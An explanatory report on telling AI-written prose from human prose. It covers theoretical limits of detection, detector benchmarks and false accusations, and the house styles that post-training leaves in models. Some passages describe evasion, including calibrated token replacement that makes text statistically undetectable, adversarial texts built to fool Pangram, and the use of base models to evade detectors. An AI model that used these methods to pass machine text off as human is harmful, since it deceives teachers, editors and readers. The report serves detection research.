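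In the harvest table, the model writes "drought" 1.5 times as often as people do, the highest ratio of any word. Suppose an editor keeps two thirds of the model's words and replaces the other third with "rain" 40% of the time, "war" 40% and "locusts" 20%. "Drought" now appears with probability ⅔ × 0.60 = 0.40, and the other three words also match the human column exactly, so no amount of text could reveal that a model was used.

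If fewer than a third of the tokens are replaced, some difference must remain. Li and colleagues prove that below the critical share, a suitable test's error rates both approach zero as the text gets longer. In general, the critical share is 1 − 1/r, where r is the largest factor by which the model overuses any token compared with a human writer, taking the writer for whom that factor is smallest.

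The kind of editing therefore matters as much as the amount. If people writing normally supplied the same third of the words, "drought" would still appear 53% of the time, and a detector could identify the machine's writing given a long enough text. An editor who knows how much the model overuses certain words can remove just enough of them to erase the evidence completely. Few real editors know these amounts, though a program trained to evade detectors might learn them approximately.

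Li and colleagues' ideal test requires knowing the range of human writers and the share of replaced words, which real investigators rarely know. But it led them to a practical improvement for existing detectors. In many detectors, a few surprising words can outweigh the rest of a text, so they capped how strongly a single token can count as evidence of human writing. When they replaced 20% of machine text with human passages in random places, the cap raised the share that one detector, Binoculars, caught by 27 percentage points at a false positive rate of 5%. At least some of the harm that mixed text does to existing detectors therefore comes from a fixable design flaw.

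### Which human lottery?

The calculation so far has mostly assumed that all human writing comes from a single probability distribution. Schnell argues that no such distribution exists. A mathematician proving a lemma, a schoolchild taking an exam and a novelist on the fifteenth version of a paragraph choose words with different probabilities. The probabilities for machine text also vary with the model, the prompt and the settings. A detector for general use therefore has to separate every plausible human source from every plausible machine source, while both keep changing.

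Schnell illustrates this with two studies of early detectors. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. Another group built detectors specifically for Graduate Record Examination essays. These detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, and the group found no disadvantage for non-native writers. Neither result necessarily applies to other writers or newer detectors.

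Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, works out what this means for a university, where the assessor usually doesn't know how a particular student writes. Suppose some students write so much like the model that their TV from it is at most δ. A detector that catches a share β of machine essays must then flag each of these students' honest essays with a probability of at least β − δ. Across all students:

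average false positive rate ≥ (share of such students) × (β − δ)

In Garland's example, 10% of students are within 0.05 of the model and the detector catches 80% of machine essays. The false positive rate is then at least 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5%. If 10,000 students each hand in one honest essay, the detector falsely accuses at least about 750 of the 1,000 students who are that close to the model. If the university caps the false positive rate at 1% for every student, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine essays. A better detector would not help, and the problem arises even if the model does not improve.

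Garland chose these figures for illustration, and they are quite demanding. The distance applies to whole essays, where small differences add up. In the yes/no example, if the model uses the feature in 50% of tokens, a student would have to use it in between 49.7% and 50.3% of tokens for a 400-token essay to be within 0.05. Garland thinks such values are plausible partly because the 2023 detectors flagged so many non-native writers. But those detectors were weak, and a strong one wouldn't necessarily make the same mistakes. Garland accepts a version of this point elsewhere, and recommends that universities run a detector on essays known to be written by humans and measure the false positive rate for each group of students.

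The inequality can also be used in reverse, to calculate from a detector's measured error rates the largest share of people who could write like a particular model. Suppose a detector catches 90% of a model's essays and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones. Then at most 1.25% of the human writers can be within a distance of 0.5 from the model, because otherwise the detector would have flagged more than 0.5% of the human essays.

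Garland's analysis also shows why it helps to know the writer. Suppose half the students in a class always put a comma before "and" in a list, the other half never do, and a model picks one habit at random for each essay. If nothing else differs, the students' essays as a group look exactly like the model's, and a detector that knows nothing about the individual student can only guess. An instructor with one earlier essay from each student could identify half of the machine essays, because they would show the wrong habit, without falsely accusing anyone.

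### What the theorem leaves open

Ganie (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from the same formulas. *Uncertainty in Authorship* argues that detection becomes impossible in the limit, since training is meant to reduce the gap between a model's probabilities and human ones. The paper's full title makes the much weaker claim that perfect detection is impossible. That is true as soon as even one text could come from either source, but a detector could still be right 99% of the time.

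Detection becomes useless only if the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text approaches zero. The theorem describes what would follow if that happened, but does not show that it will. Ganie's prediction depends on training closing the gap, and neither a better average score nor post-training guarantees that.

Pinsker's inequality, which Ganie uses, shows roughly how closely a model would have to match human writing. It limits TV using the extra loss, the bits that a model wastes because its probabilities differ from the human ones, added up over the whole text. Guaranteeing a TV of at most 0.1 for a 400-token passage requires an average extra loss of at most about 0.00007 bits per token. The model that gave "drought" 0.7 and "rain" 0.3, when people were evenly split, wasted 0.126 bits on that one word. The inequality is slightly stricter than necessary, but in the yes/no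 example the true limit is only about one and a half times higher. For a text of 40,000 tokens, the average extra loss per token would have to be a hundred times smaller.

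## Can machine prose be told from human prose today?

The theoretical limit on detection depends on how much human and machine prose differ, and in late 2026 they still differ a lot. On ordinary English text, the best detectors catch about 97% of text written entirely by a model and almost never flag human text. They do noticeably worse on some kinds of text, and how far to trust a flag against a particular writer depends on more than the detector's accuracy.

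### How detectors work

Some detectors feed a text to a language model token by token and record the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Suppose a text begins "The harvest failed because of the", and the model gives "drought" a probability of 0.35, "rain" 0.12 and "goats" 0.001. A token with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so "drought" scores 1.5 bits, "rain" 3.1 and "goats" 10. The detector averages these scores over the whole text, and perplexity is 2 raised to the power of that average. A text that averages 3 bits per token has a perplexity of 8, the same as if every token had been one of eight equally likely options.

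Machine text tends to have low perplexity, which means a language model can predict its words easily. This is because a model mostly picks tokens it gives a high probability, and other models usually give those tokens a high probability too. People choose unlikely words more often. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much the predictability varies across the text. The commercial detector GPTZero relies on both measures, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors.

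The other two, Pangram and Originality.ai, are classifiers. Developers collect many texts, label each one as human or machine, and train a program to reproduce the labels, without specifying which features of the text should count. Pangram's developers also look for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags, train it further on those, and repeat, a technique called hard-negative mining. They say this pushes its false positive rate towards zero.

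A classifier can go out of date because it learns only from the texts in its training set. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested a free classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. On news articles by Claude Sonnet 4, its AUROC was 0.40, which is worse than guessing and means it tended to rate the human articles as more machine-like than Claude's.

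A newer method is to paste the text into a general-purpose language model and ask who wrote it. Earlier studies found that this worked less well than a trained classifier, but Desai and colleagues show that it now works about as well. Their prompt has the model judge the ideas and the prose separately. The model lists its observations, with quotations, before it gives a verdict, and estimates the share that AI produced from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counts as AI.

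The wording of the prompt matters more for attributing ideas than for attributing prose. GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly attributed human ideas to AI 22.9% of the time when asked a bare question, but only 2.2% of the time when given the full prompt. Its accuracy on prose hardly changed, going from 88% to 90%.

Unlike most detectors, a prompted model also gives reasons for its answer. In one test story, about a lantern and a firefly, a person retold a model's plot. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI, citing the stock plot and the stated moral, and the prose to a person, citing slips such as "mistook greatness with size". The reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer, but different models mostly cited the same evidence for the same text.

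### Results on 36,427 documents

Desai and colleagues combined 24 public datasets of peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction, web pages and academic writing. After they removed documents with ambiguous labels and those that some model had failed to answer, 36,427 remained, averaging about 750 words. People produced both the ideas and the prose in 11,689 documents, and models produced both in 16,149. In another 8,539, a model wrote, rewrote or polished prose that expressed a person's ideas. Only 50 had AI ideas in human prose, the short stories that Rajendhran and colleagues had collected.

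They ran ten language models on the full collection. These are the results for four of them and for Pangram:

| Detector | Fully machine texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine prose on human ideas caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 0.01% | 81.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 0.10% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 0.10% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 2.15% | 62.5% |
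| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0.00% | Not scored |

The false positive rates come from 9,687 human texts in English. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of them as machine-written and Pangram flagged none. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each flagged about ten, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, flagged about 200.

These figures also mean that the total variation distance between human and machine prose is at least about 0.97 for the texts in this collection. It could be smaller for other models, other prompts or shorter texts.

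The near-zero false positive rates apply only to English. Desai and colleagues measured them after excluding 2,002 human documents, including everything in other languages, because they suspected that some contained machine translation or AI-written summaries. Over all 11,689 human documents, Gemini 4 Carbon misclassified about 0.3%, or roughly 35. It made only one error in the English set, so nearly all the others must be among the 2,002 excluded documents, which would put its error rate there between 1% and 2%. Either many of those documents do contain machine writing, or the detector is less reliable outside clean English prose.

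They also tested 72 models released since July 2024 on a sample of 860 documents, scoring how often each model was right about both the ideas and the prose. Tossing a coin for each question would give 25%. GPT-4o, from August 2024, scored 27%, GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 59%, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, scored 91%. Other models released that November scored lower, including Gemini 4 Neon at 89% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 83%. The best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached 63%.

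These scores give equal weight to the four combinations of human and AI ideas and prose, so the 50 stories with AI ideas in human prose determine a quarter of each model's score. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of those stories and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. That difference accounts for nearly all the 18-point gap between their overall scores. The rise in scores since 2024 is too large to come from these 50 stories alone, but the ranking of the leading models depends heavily on them.

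Models that do well on general benchmarks also tend to be better at detecting machine text, with a correlation of 0.94 across 61 models. Desai and colleagues suggest that one reason may be the amount of machine text in newer models' training data, though they did not test this directly. In filtered web text from August 2026, 31% of tokens were labeled as AI.

Most of the 24 datasets were already public, so the models might have seen the documents and their labels during training. To check, Desai and colleagues collected 200 stories that authors published or models generated after Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were trained. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified whether the prose was human or machine in 98.7% of the stories, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 96.5%. Both results were less than two percentage points below the model's accuracy on the older fiction.

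The researchers also checked whether the models relied on dates, since a text from 2015 must be human. They changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, and the leading models changed at most four verdicts each on ideas or on prose, no more than when they judged the same text twice. Claude Opus 5.5 did sometimes reason from dates, and this often misled it when a model had rewritten an old human text.

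One of the twelve researchers, Bradley Emi, works at Pangram Labs, which also donated credits for the project. Another works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The main finding doesn't favor Pangram, since it means that a general-purpose model can do the same job for much less money. At standard prices, GPT-6.1 Sol costs about $27 per thousand documents and Pangram $376. Still, Pangram scored very well in a study co-written by one of its employees, so tests by other groups are worth looking at.

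### Tests by other groups

Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, published a detection test in September 2026 that used private writing samples, which models are much less likely to have seen in training. Desai and colleagues report that in this test, too, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors at recognising machine prose.

Jabarian and Imas, two economists at the University of Chicago, tested the detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai in 2025. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels, and had each of four models write a counterpart to every passage. Across all combinations of genre and model, AUROC was at least 0.9979 for Pangram, 0.984 for Originality.ai and 0.96 for GPTZero.

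They also compared how much machine text each detector catches when its threshold is set to meet a limit on false accusations. A school might decide, for example, that no more than 0.5% of human-written essays may be flagged. Only Pangram met the 0.5% limit without losing accuracy.

These are probably best-case results. Half of the human passages came from novels published before 2000, which may be easier to tell from a modern chatbot's output than a student's essay is. In part of the analysis, Jabarian and Imas also chose each detector's threshold using the same passages they used to measure its errors. They expect detectors, language models and evasion tools to keep changing in response to one another, and recommend regular public audits.

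Epoch AI tested newer versions of the same three products on 495 human passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, 16 of them fiction. The three detectors missed at most two of the 297 passages that models had written from short, plain prompts.

Other researchers have reached much less favourable conclusions. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li found that seven detectors from academic research, including Binoculars, performed poorly on subjects and models that were new to the detectors. According to the University of Florida's *Watching the detectors*, Patrick Traynor and colleagues examined commercial tools for finding AI text in scientific papers and judged them "poorly suited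 for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". We can therefore infer little about one detector from another's results, and scientific writing may be especially hard to classify.

### Where detectors fail

The leading language models are worst at detecting machine prose when it expresses human ideas. In the 860-document sample, they recognised the prose as AI-written in 77% to 81% of such texts, and the best models with downloadable weights did so in 51% to 62%. When a model had supplied both the ideas and the prose, the leading models recognised 96% or more.

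Some of these errors depend on the definition of AI writing, which here includes human texts that a model had merely polished. A university that allows polishing would not want a detector to flag those texts, but one that bans it could not rely on these detectors to enforce the rule. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on such texts, so how well it would do on them is unknown.

Short texts contain less evidence of who or what wrote them. The Amazon reviews in Jabarian and Imas's collection averaged about 80 words, and GPTZero's AUROC on them was between 0.96 and 0.985, depending on the model that wrote the machine versions. On résumés, which averaged about 790 words, its AUROC was 1. Jabarian and Imas considered GPTZero and Originality.ai unsuitable for passages of fewer than 50 words. Pangram did surprisingly well on these passages, though its results are still a weak basis for judging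 a single comment or a brief email.

The newest texts are also difficult. Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 American news articles and op-eds from 10 and 11 November 2026, after the release of all the models in this test. Nobody knows for certain who wrote them, so the researchers used Pangram's verdicts as the standard. Pangram labelled 188 as AI and 812 as human, and the language models agreed with it to different degrees:

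| Detector | Share of Pangram's 188 AI articles flagged | Share of Pangram's 812 human articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 95% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 78% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75% | 20.6% |

Of the 188 articles that Pangram labelled as AI, Gemini 4 Carbon labelled 41 as human. If Pangram was right about all 188, Gemini missed 22% of them, compared with under 3% of the fully machine-written texts in the older collection. If Gemini was right about the 41, Pangram wrongly labelled nearly 5% of about 850 human articles as AI. Each may have been right about some of the 41, but at least one detector did much worse on fresh news than on the benchmarks. Desai and colleagues suggest that newer models may have written some of the articles. Articles that a reporter and a model wrote together could also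 explain some of the disagreement.

Detectors also miss more AI text when a model imitates a particular writer. Epoch AI had three models imitate the authors whose passages it had collected. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Some of Pangram's and GPTZero's misses were "mixed" verdicts, and counting those as catches lowers their figures to 6% and 9%. Imitations of scientists were the hardest to detect, and each detector missed at least about a quarter of them. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is a small sample, and Epoch AI tested Pangram 3.3.2, an earlier version than Desai and colleagues used.

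Detectors do much worse against people who set out to defeat them. The Reuters Institute, which studies journalism at the University of Oxford, describes a test by Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of the publication Indicator. Mantzarlis put together 588 AI-generated texts to make Pangram fail, and it labelled 86% of them as human. Because he chose the texts for their difficulty, the result does not estimate how often Pangram misses ordinary machine text. But a "human" verdict is weak evidence when the writer had both a reason to evade the detector and the means to do it. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught most text after a commercial rewriting tool had altered it, but resistance to one such tool does not protect a detector against every method of evasion.

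### False accusations since 2023

Much of the distrust of detectors goes back to a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which found an average false positive rate of 61.3% on essays by non-native speakers. Schnell reports that all seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 essays, and that 89 were flagged by at least one.

The false positives came mainly from low perplexity, which means the text was easy for a language model to predict. People who write in a second language may use a smaller vocabulary and familiar constructions, which makes their prose easy to predict. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained AI writing.

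The leading detectors of 2026 do not seem to repeat this mistake. Desai and colleagues collected 657 essays by learners of English, which should all be among the 9,687 English texts on which they measured false positives. If so, Pangram flagged none of the 657 and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged at most one. This rules out rates like those of 2023, at least for similar writers, but not a small bias. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.5% of such writers would still have about a 4% chance of flagging none of 657.

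Other groups may still face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged. Originality.ai flagged 10% of the human fiction in Epoch AI's test but only 1% of the blogs and scientific writing. Someone who relied on its overall rate of 4% would underestimate the risk to novelists. The same problem could affect any kind of writer whom a test includes in small numbers or leaves out.

### What a flag proves about one person

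The probability that a machine wrote a flagged text depends on how common machine text is as well as on the detector.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 texts are machine-written and that a detector catches 97 of them. The other 9,900 texts are human, and the number of false accusations depends on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
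|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.5% | 97 | about 50 | 66% |
| 0.01% | 97 | about 1 | 99% |

Desai and colleagues report all three rates. Gemini 4 Carbon's false positive rate was 0.01% on the English benchmark texts. If Pangram's verdicts were correct, the false positive rates on the November news articles were 0.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 5% for GPT-6.1 Sol. If machine text is this rare, a flag from Gemini 4 Carbon may be almost conclusive on text like the benchmark, but a third of its flags may be wrong on text like recent news.

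The most favourable row also needs some caution, because no test of this size can distinguish a false positive rate of 0.03% from zero. If Pangram's true rate were 0.03%, it would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 9,687 texts. At that rate it would flag three human texts out of 9,900, and 97% of its flags would be right, which is still very good.

A detector's flags are more reliable when machine text is common. Pangram classified nearly a fifth of the November news articles as AI. If a fifth of texts really are machine-written, a detector that catches 97% of them and wrongly flags 5% of human texts will be right about 83% of the texts it flags. If instructors check every essay with the same detector, a much larger share of the flags will be false in a class where hardly anybody uses AI than in one where students use it heavily.

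These calculations use the average false positive rate, but the accused writer may not be average. Someone whose natural style resembles a model's is more likely to be falsely flagged, probably on everything they write. A second flagged essay by the same student therefore adds less evidence than it seems to. Using several detectors has a similar problem. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon agreed about the prose of 96% to 97% of the documents and mostly cited the same evidence, so if one misjudges a writer's prose, the others may well misjudge it too.

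A detector's score can also mislead people. Pangram displays the percentage of a text that it classifies as AI-generated or AI-assisted. When a writer at the Reuters Institute submitted a short ChatGPT answer, Pangram rated it 100% AI-generated with low confidence. An editor who saw only "100%" could easily mistake it for certainty.

Mantzarlis told the Reuters Institute that the detector Pangram is probably "a pretty solid tool" for large collections, such as when estimating how much of a newsroom's output is AI-generated. A few errors among thousands of articles hardly affect such an estimate, and making it doesn't require accusing anyone. Mantzarlis is "extremely worried" about using Pangram in individual cases and recommends treating detectors as only one part of an investigation. An editor can also compare the text with the reporter's older articles, ask about the writing process, and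 request the document's history.

A flag from a strong detector, such as one that is right 99% of the time in a comparable setting, can still justify asking those questions. But the flag is evidence about the wording, and whether the person broke a rule is a separate matter.

People can disagree badly about such evidence. In May 2026, for example, a writer was accused of using AI in a story that went on to win the overall Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Granta, the literary magazine that had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for this. The writer was eventually cleared of misconduct.

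Desai and colleagues argue that Granta was "not naive, but just a few months early". They do not report which version of Claude the magazine asked, or how it worded the question. Of the 72 models they tested, the newest Claude for most of May was Opus 4.7, which mislabelled the prose of about one in six documents in their sample. Fable 5.2, released in November, mislabelled about one in thirteen, and most of its errors were on texts in which a model had only written up or polished a person's ideas.

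## Why does machine prose keep a recognisable style, and could that end?

In late 2026, detectors work mainly because chatbots have writing habits that people have less often or not at all. Most of these habits come from post-training, which rewards answers that raters or automatic graders score highly, even if few people would write them.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Suppose, with invented figures, that people end one in five answers to a certain kind of question with a summary, and that a base model does the same. In post-training, raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in whether they end with a summary, and choose the one with the summary 60% of the time.

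Common post-training methods look for a model that raters like and that also stays close to the model it started from. If p is an answer's starting probability, r is its score and β sets the penalty for moving away, the best compromise is:

new probability ∝ p × e^(r/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the results still need rescaling to sum to one. The usual scoring method converts a 60:40 preference into a score difference of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, a common setting, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a summary by 1.5^10, or about 58. The odds rise from 1:4 to about 14:1, so the model ends 94% of its answers with a summary. Real training usually stops short of this optimum but moves in the same direction, so raters who only slightly preferred summaries may get them nearly every time.

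A better base model would not prevent this. Even if it started at the human rate of 20%, the same raters would still push it towards 94%. If a more capable model also satisfies raters more consistently, it could write less like a person than its predecessor did.

Raters also seem to share some tastes. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research arguing that raters systematically prefer familiar text, which pushes models towards the most typical answer. It also describes a study that traced the names, settings and professions that recur in AI stories to the preference data, not the pretraining text. An article in *Scientific American* suggests that models may also repeat words within a text because using a word once primes them to use it again.

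### Measuring the shift

Some of the habits are grammatical. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart et al., 2025) compared the grammar and rhetoric of human and machine text. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Is it human or is it AI*, the models used present participle clauses at two to five times the human rate, as in GPT-4o's "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". They used nominalisations (nouns made from other words, such as "failure" from "fail") at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. GPT-4o also used passives that name no agent, such as "the window was broken", half as often as people. The differences were largest for post-trained models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may have other habits, but later work has also found the contrast between base and post-trained models.

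Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test of that contrast in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They gave base models and their post-trained versions the same openings from human-written scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human continuation, so that length could not explain the result. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations as AI and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%.

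Anand and colleagues also compared continuations without a detector, by searching a large index of public text from before 2023 for the longest run of words that matched each part of a continuation. In all five kinds of writing, human continuations had the longest matches, followed by those of base models and then post-trained models. The human figure is probably somewhat inflated because the index may contain some of the human texts, but this doesn't affect the comparison between base and post-trained models.

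The 9.2% figure reflects the base models' best output, because Anand and colleagues discarded text that had broken down and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to help choose coherent continuations. Some of the models were also small, such as the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Even so, post-training changed the detectors' results far more than one would expect if the detectors were simply responding to machine text.

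Li, Zhu and colleagues compared versions of OLMo, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers publish it as it stood after pretraining and after each of three post-training stages: learning from example answers, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each version continued human-written stories, 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a self-publishing site. The human continuations tended to stay on one subject for several sentences and then jump to another, while the models moved between subjects in more even steps. On the *New Yorker* stories, the unevenness of these steps was 8% below the human level after pretraining, 15% below after the first post-training stage, and 22% below after the last.

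The range of emotion and style narrowed too. Conflict, surprise and curiosity gave way to neutral sentences, and the stylistic differences between the three sources of stories were more than 90% smaller than in human writing. The fully trained model continued a *New Yorker* story and a self-published one in nearly the same style.

Part of the change at the first stage may come from the prompt, because the base model received only the story, while the later versions also received an instruction in chat format. The results come from one family of models and do not show which training data or rewards caused the narrowing. They do suggest that a little of the flatness is already there after pretraining.

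### Which laboratory's model wrote it?

Several studies from 2026 found that models from different laboratories write alike, with similar plots and a dense style that people find hard to read. But the models can still differ from one another in smaller, consistent ways, so it may be possible to tell the laboratories apart. According to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, the linguist Rudnicka found that in texts about diabetes, ChatGPT wrote "glucose" where Gemini wrote "blood sugar". Differences between models also affect detection. Geng and Poibeau cite a test in which the detector Binoculars had an AUROC of only 0.55 on Claude's texts, barely better than guessing, but at least 0.88 on those of several other models.

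Desai and colleagues tested how far such differences go. They collected stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 models from 11 laboratories, released between September 2024 and October 2026, with 25 assignments of each kind. They then asked five models who had written each text, without giving them a list of candidates:

| Model making the guess | Right laboratory, texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Right laboratory, texts from eight others | Exact model, all texts |
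|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Random guessing among the three big laboratories would be right 33% of the time, so the top three models must be detecting real differences between the laboratories' prose. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic regardless of the text.

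A verdict such as "Anthropic" is almost certainly right if only the big three laboratories could have produced the text. It is much weaker evidence if any of the 11 laboratories could have, because the guessing models often attributed smaller laboratories' texts to a famous one.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 could almost never name a recent model exactly. On texts by models released in 2026, Fable 5.2 got one right out of 1,792 and Opus 5.5 got none. On texts by the three oldest models, released before mid-2025, Fable 5.2 was right 64% of the time and Opus 5.5 about half the time. When they were wrong, they usually named an older model from the same laboratory. One would expect this if they had learned each style from text on the web, which contains little writing by new models. But Opus 5.5 recognised the laboratories behind two models released after it, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4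 Argon. This suggests that a laboratory's style carries over from one release to the next, at least for a while.

### House styles

Desai and colleagues also asked for explanations, and looked for traits that came up much more often for one laboratory than for the others. GPT's stories have clipped dialogue and aphoristic lines, and its news articles hedge claims and point out missing evidence where other models would supply a detail. Claude's stories have recurring motifs and quiet endings, and its op-eds concede an opposing point before answering it. Gemini's prose has stacked adjectives, intensifiers and clichés, and its news articles contain invented sources and quotations.

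The models also differ in punctuation. GPT uses curly quotation marks and leaves out the comma before "and" in a list. Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks.

These profiles rest on the models' own explanations, but it is somewhat reassuring that Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon described the big three laboratories in largely the same way. Copy-editing would remove the punctuation habits, but changing how an op-ed treats the other side would mean rewriting it. All the texts came from ordinary assignments, and a user who asks for a different voice might not get the house style.

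### Styles that models inherit

Developers sometimes train a model on the output of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. The new model may pick up the stronger model's style along with its abilities. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and later Zhipu and Alibaba. Elon Musk testified that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and according to a US government advisory, Alibaba and MiniMax distilled GPT-5.

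The guesses that Desai and colleagues collected fit these reports. The three strongest models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT. Claude Fable 5.2 had recognised Moonshot as the source of 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by Kimi K2.6, the two releases before K3, so Kimi's prose apparently changed.

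A model that wrongly attributes a text to Claude may not know the real author and may be falling back on a famous name, so the guess alone doesn't show that the text resembles Claude's writing. Desai and colleagues concluded that this fallback explains most of the cases in which texts by models with downloadable weights were attributed to Claude, because the explanations given for those guesses mentioned few of Claude's particular traits.

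Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. In their texts, all three strong models noted the dry wit they associated with Claude, and Claude Opus 5.5 also noted endings that return to the opening. Claude Opus 5.5 had attributed 88% of the texts by an older model, Kimi K2, to Claude, and Gemini 4 Argon had attributed 93%, but both found far more of Claude's traits in K3's texts. Desai and colleagues found the same shifts in a separate statistical analysis of style, even after removing the dense style that recent models share.

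This is good evidence of resemblance, but only indirect evidence of distillation. A model could also pick up some of Claude's habits from the large amount of machine text on the web, and similar rater preferences could account for some of the resemblance. An abrupt change between two releases is harder to explain in either way. Whatever the cause, the style may lead an investigator to the laboratory whose writing a model learned from, rather than the one that made the model.

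### Could developers remove the style?

The base-model results are the best reason to think that the gap between machine and human prose could close. The same network's prose mostly passed as human before post-training and became detectable after it, so generating text token by token doesn't inevitably produce the style. Dhingra and Pruthi (2026) report in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* that Pangram acknowledges that base-model text is outside its detector's scope.

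If the style is a by-product of post-training, developers can change it by changing the post-training. In the summary example, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 would multiply the odds of a summary by only 2.25, so the model would end 36% of its answers with one instead of 94%. Li, Zhu and colleagues mention two methods that address the narrowing directly. One trains on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer is unusual as well as good, and the other adds a term to the training objective that rewards unusual answers.

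Raising β would weaken the style, but also everything else that post-training teaches, including following instructions. Rewarding variety would widen a model's range without necessarily making its habits match people's. If people end with a summary one time in five, a model that does so half the time is more varied than before but still easy to tell from people over many answers. Developers can make a popular assistant without matching human proportions, and ordinary post-training does not reward a model for matching them.

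Pangram's *When Will AI Become Undetectable?* (2026) argues that the style will last because a model is always a single author, however capable it becomes, and even a 150-word passage involves a very large number of small decisions. Assistant training constrains those decisions, since the text has to be helpful, clear and readable, and models produce so much text that a detector's developers have plenty of chances to learn their habits. Aerts (2026), in *How does Pangram work?*, adds that preferences instilled by training are very hard to keep out of the text.

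Pangram sells a detector, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and part of its argument goes too far. The company predicts that detection will remain solvable "as long as models are trained systems". Base models are trained systems too, and Pangram flagged fewer than one in ten of their texts. Its argument about assistants is better because it depends on how developers train models, not just on the fact that they do. *Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026) also shows that human and AI documents move further apart at successive layers of the company's detector. But Pangram trained the detector to separate them, so this can't establish how far apart they would be for a different method or for the next generation of models.

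The missed base-model texts also don't prove that no detector could catch them. A detector trained on many examples might learn to use the remaining differences from human writing, such as the 8% shortfall in unevenness that Li, Zhu and colleagues measured. Because that difference is small, the detector would probably need longer texts and would risk flagging more human writing.

So far, detectors have caught up when styles changed. In February 2026, after users complained that its detector was missing text by Claude Opus 4.6, Pangram added that model's output to its training data and reported that it could then detect Opus 4.6 as well as any other leading model. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar update in May for Claude 4.7 and for GPT-5.4 and later models. Both accounts come from the vendor, and they show that a new model's prose can be harder to detect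 for a period after its release. General-purpose models may shorten that period, since they have become better at detecting machine text as their general ability has improved.

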